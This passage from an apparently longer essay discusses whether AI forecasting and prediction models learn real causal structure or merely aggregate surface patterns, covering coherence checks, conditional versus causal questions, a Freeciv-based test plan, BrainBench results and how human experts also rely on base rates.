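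A check like this gives a result without waiting for events. It also seems to measure something useful, since the forecasters that did better on the paper's checks tended to have better Brier scores. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Luo and Love suggest that comparing their forward and backward models can serve as a similar check.

Someone who knows nothing about economics can still make coherent forecasts. Giving 50% to the rate cut, 50% to lower unemployment if the cut happens and 25% to both obeys the rule. Software can also produce coherence that the underlying model lacks. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes how the company's agent forecasts both branches of a conditional question together to keep them consistent. This is sensible, but it makes the agent's coherence weak evidence about what the language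 model has learned.

#### Conditional and causal questions

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, but gives no scores. They seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question is. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement, and in late 2026 they were working on a benchmark to measure it.

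A good conditional forecast doesn't require knowledge of causes. Suppose the question is whether a recession is more likely if Democrats win an election, and the winner actually has no effect on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be weak or strong in the election year. Democrats win 70% of the time when it is weak and 40% when it is strong, and a recession follows 60% of weak years and 20% of strong ones. The chance of a recession is then 45% if Democrats win and 33% if Republicans win. A model that has learned only these associations would answer the conditional question correctly but give the wrong answer about whether Democratic victories cause recessions.

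One remedy is to compare only years with similar background conditions. Among weak years, the chance of a recession is 60% whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Ten such background factors have 1,024 combinations even if each factor has only two values. A person could hardly forecast every combination, but an AI system could do so at modest cost. At least one company tries something like this, but no one has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the important factor were missing from the list.

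Researchers can't rerun an election to check a model's answer about cause and effect, so the institute plans to use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's effect. Success in the game wouldn't prove that a model understands real economies. But if a model forecast the game well and still confused causes with associations, that would be strong evidence that models combine surface patterns.

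The institute's researchers also observed that when someone tells a forecasting system to assume very fast AI progress, it raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what the assumption implies for each. This observation is informal, but it is what we would expect from a system that associates "fast progress" with higher numbers.

### Applying the tests to experts' questions

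The best argument that the models learn underlying structure begins with the variety of their predictions. A few general regularities would cover thousands of different experiments more simply than a separate association for each kind. The probes and the hidden-city experiment show that models can learn such regularities from text, at least for geography and simple functions. On BrainBench, the models did best when they had the text of the right study, which helped them more than its general topic alone. Wen and colleagues' system was also right on most of the unpublished pairs of AI research ideas, whose results it could not have remembered.

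The case for aggregation is that combining surface patterns can explain most of the same scores, even if the models learned no underlying mechanism. BrainBench only requires a model to judge which of two results fits a method better, and even a very small model matched the experts. A model that small seems unlikely to contain a working account of the brain. Models tuned to compare AI research ideas lost much of their accuracy outside language processing, as they would if they had mainly learned one field's habits. GPT-4.5 nearly copied market prices. In photo location, models often gave invented or mistaken reasons for correct answers, although bad explanations are weak evidence about how they reached those answers.

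For neuroscience, the evidence seems to favour aggregation of a fairly abstract kind. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we treat them as ends of a scale, because an association between a method and a result can be narrow or general:

- Papers that mention a certain drug usually report less activity.
- Silencing inhibitory cells usually makes neighbouring cells more active.
- Removing a restraint usually increases whatever it was holding back.

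The last of these applies to genes and animal populations as well as brain cells, and would support a guess about a circuit that nobody has studied. Many biologists would call it a mechanism, though a statistician could just as well call it a correlation over very broad categories. In practice, the label matters less than how far from familiar cases a model's predictions remain accurate.

Models may also move along this scale as they train. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training and found that it first grouped intersections by which turns were legal there, and only later represented individual intersections precisely. This shortcut persisted in the finished model and made its mistakes less harmful, because when the model mistook one intersection for another, it often still chose a turn that was legal at the actual intersection.

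The taxi model suggests another possible reason experts led in some tests. A model can contain the right structure but apply it to the wrong case. In *SciPredict*, models had much of the relevant background knowledge but were bad at choosing which parts to use. Their problem may have been closer to misapplying the right structure than to lacking it.

#### Human experts use patterns too

Experts do not always reason from mechanisms either, so it would be unfair to compare the models with experts as if they did. A simple formula reproduced much of what Goldberg's clinical psychologists did. GeoGuessr champions recognise road markings and electricity poles, and few need to know why a country chose its poles. Astral Codex Ten describes the usual winning strategy in forecasting as taking a base rate from historical data and adjusting it slightly for the present case, which is roughly what pattern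 aggregation means.

A model that only combines patterns can beat experts fairly if it combines more of them or combines them better. It does worse when the past is a poor guide, but so do people. For example, top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI has since solved one. Some researchers see these misses as a single run of bad luck, because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. Others suspect that base rates work badly in this field and that forecasters would have done better by reasoning from general principles, such as the steady gains from larger models.
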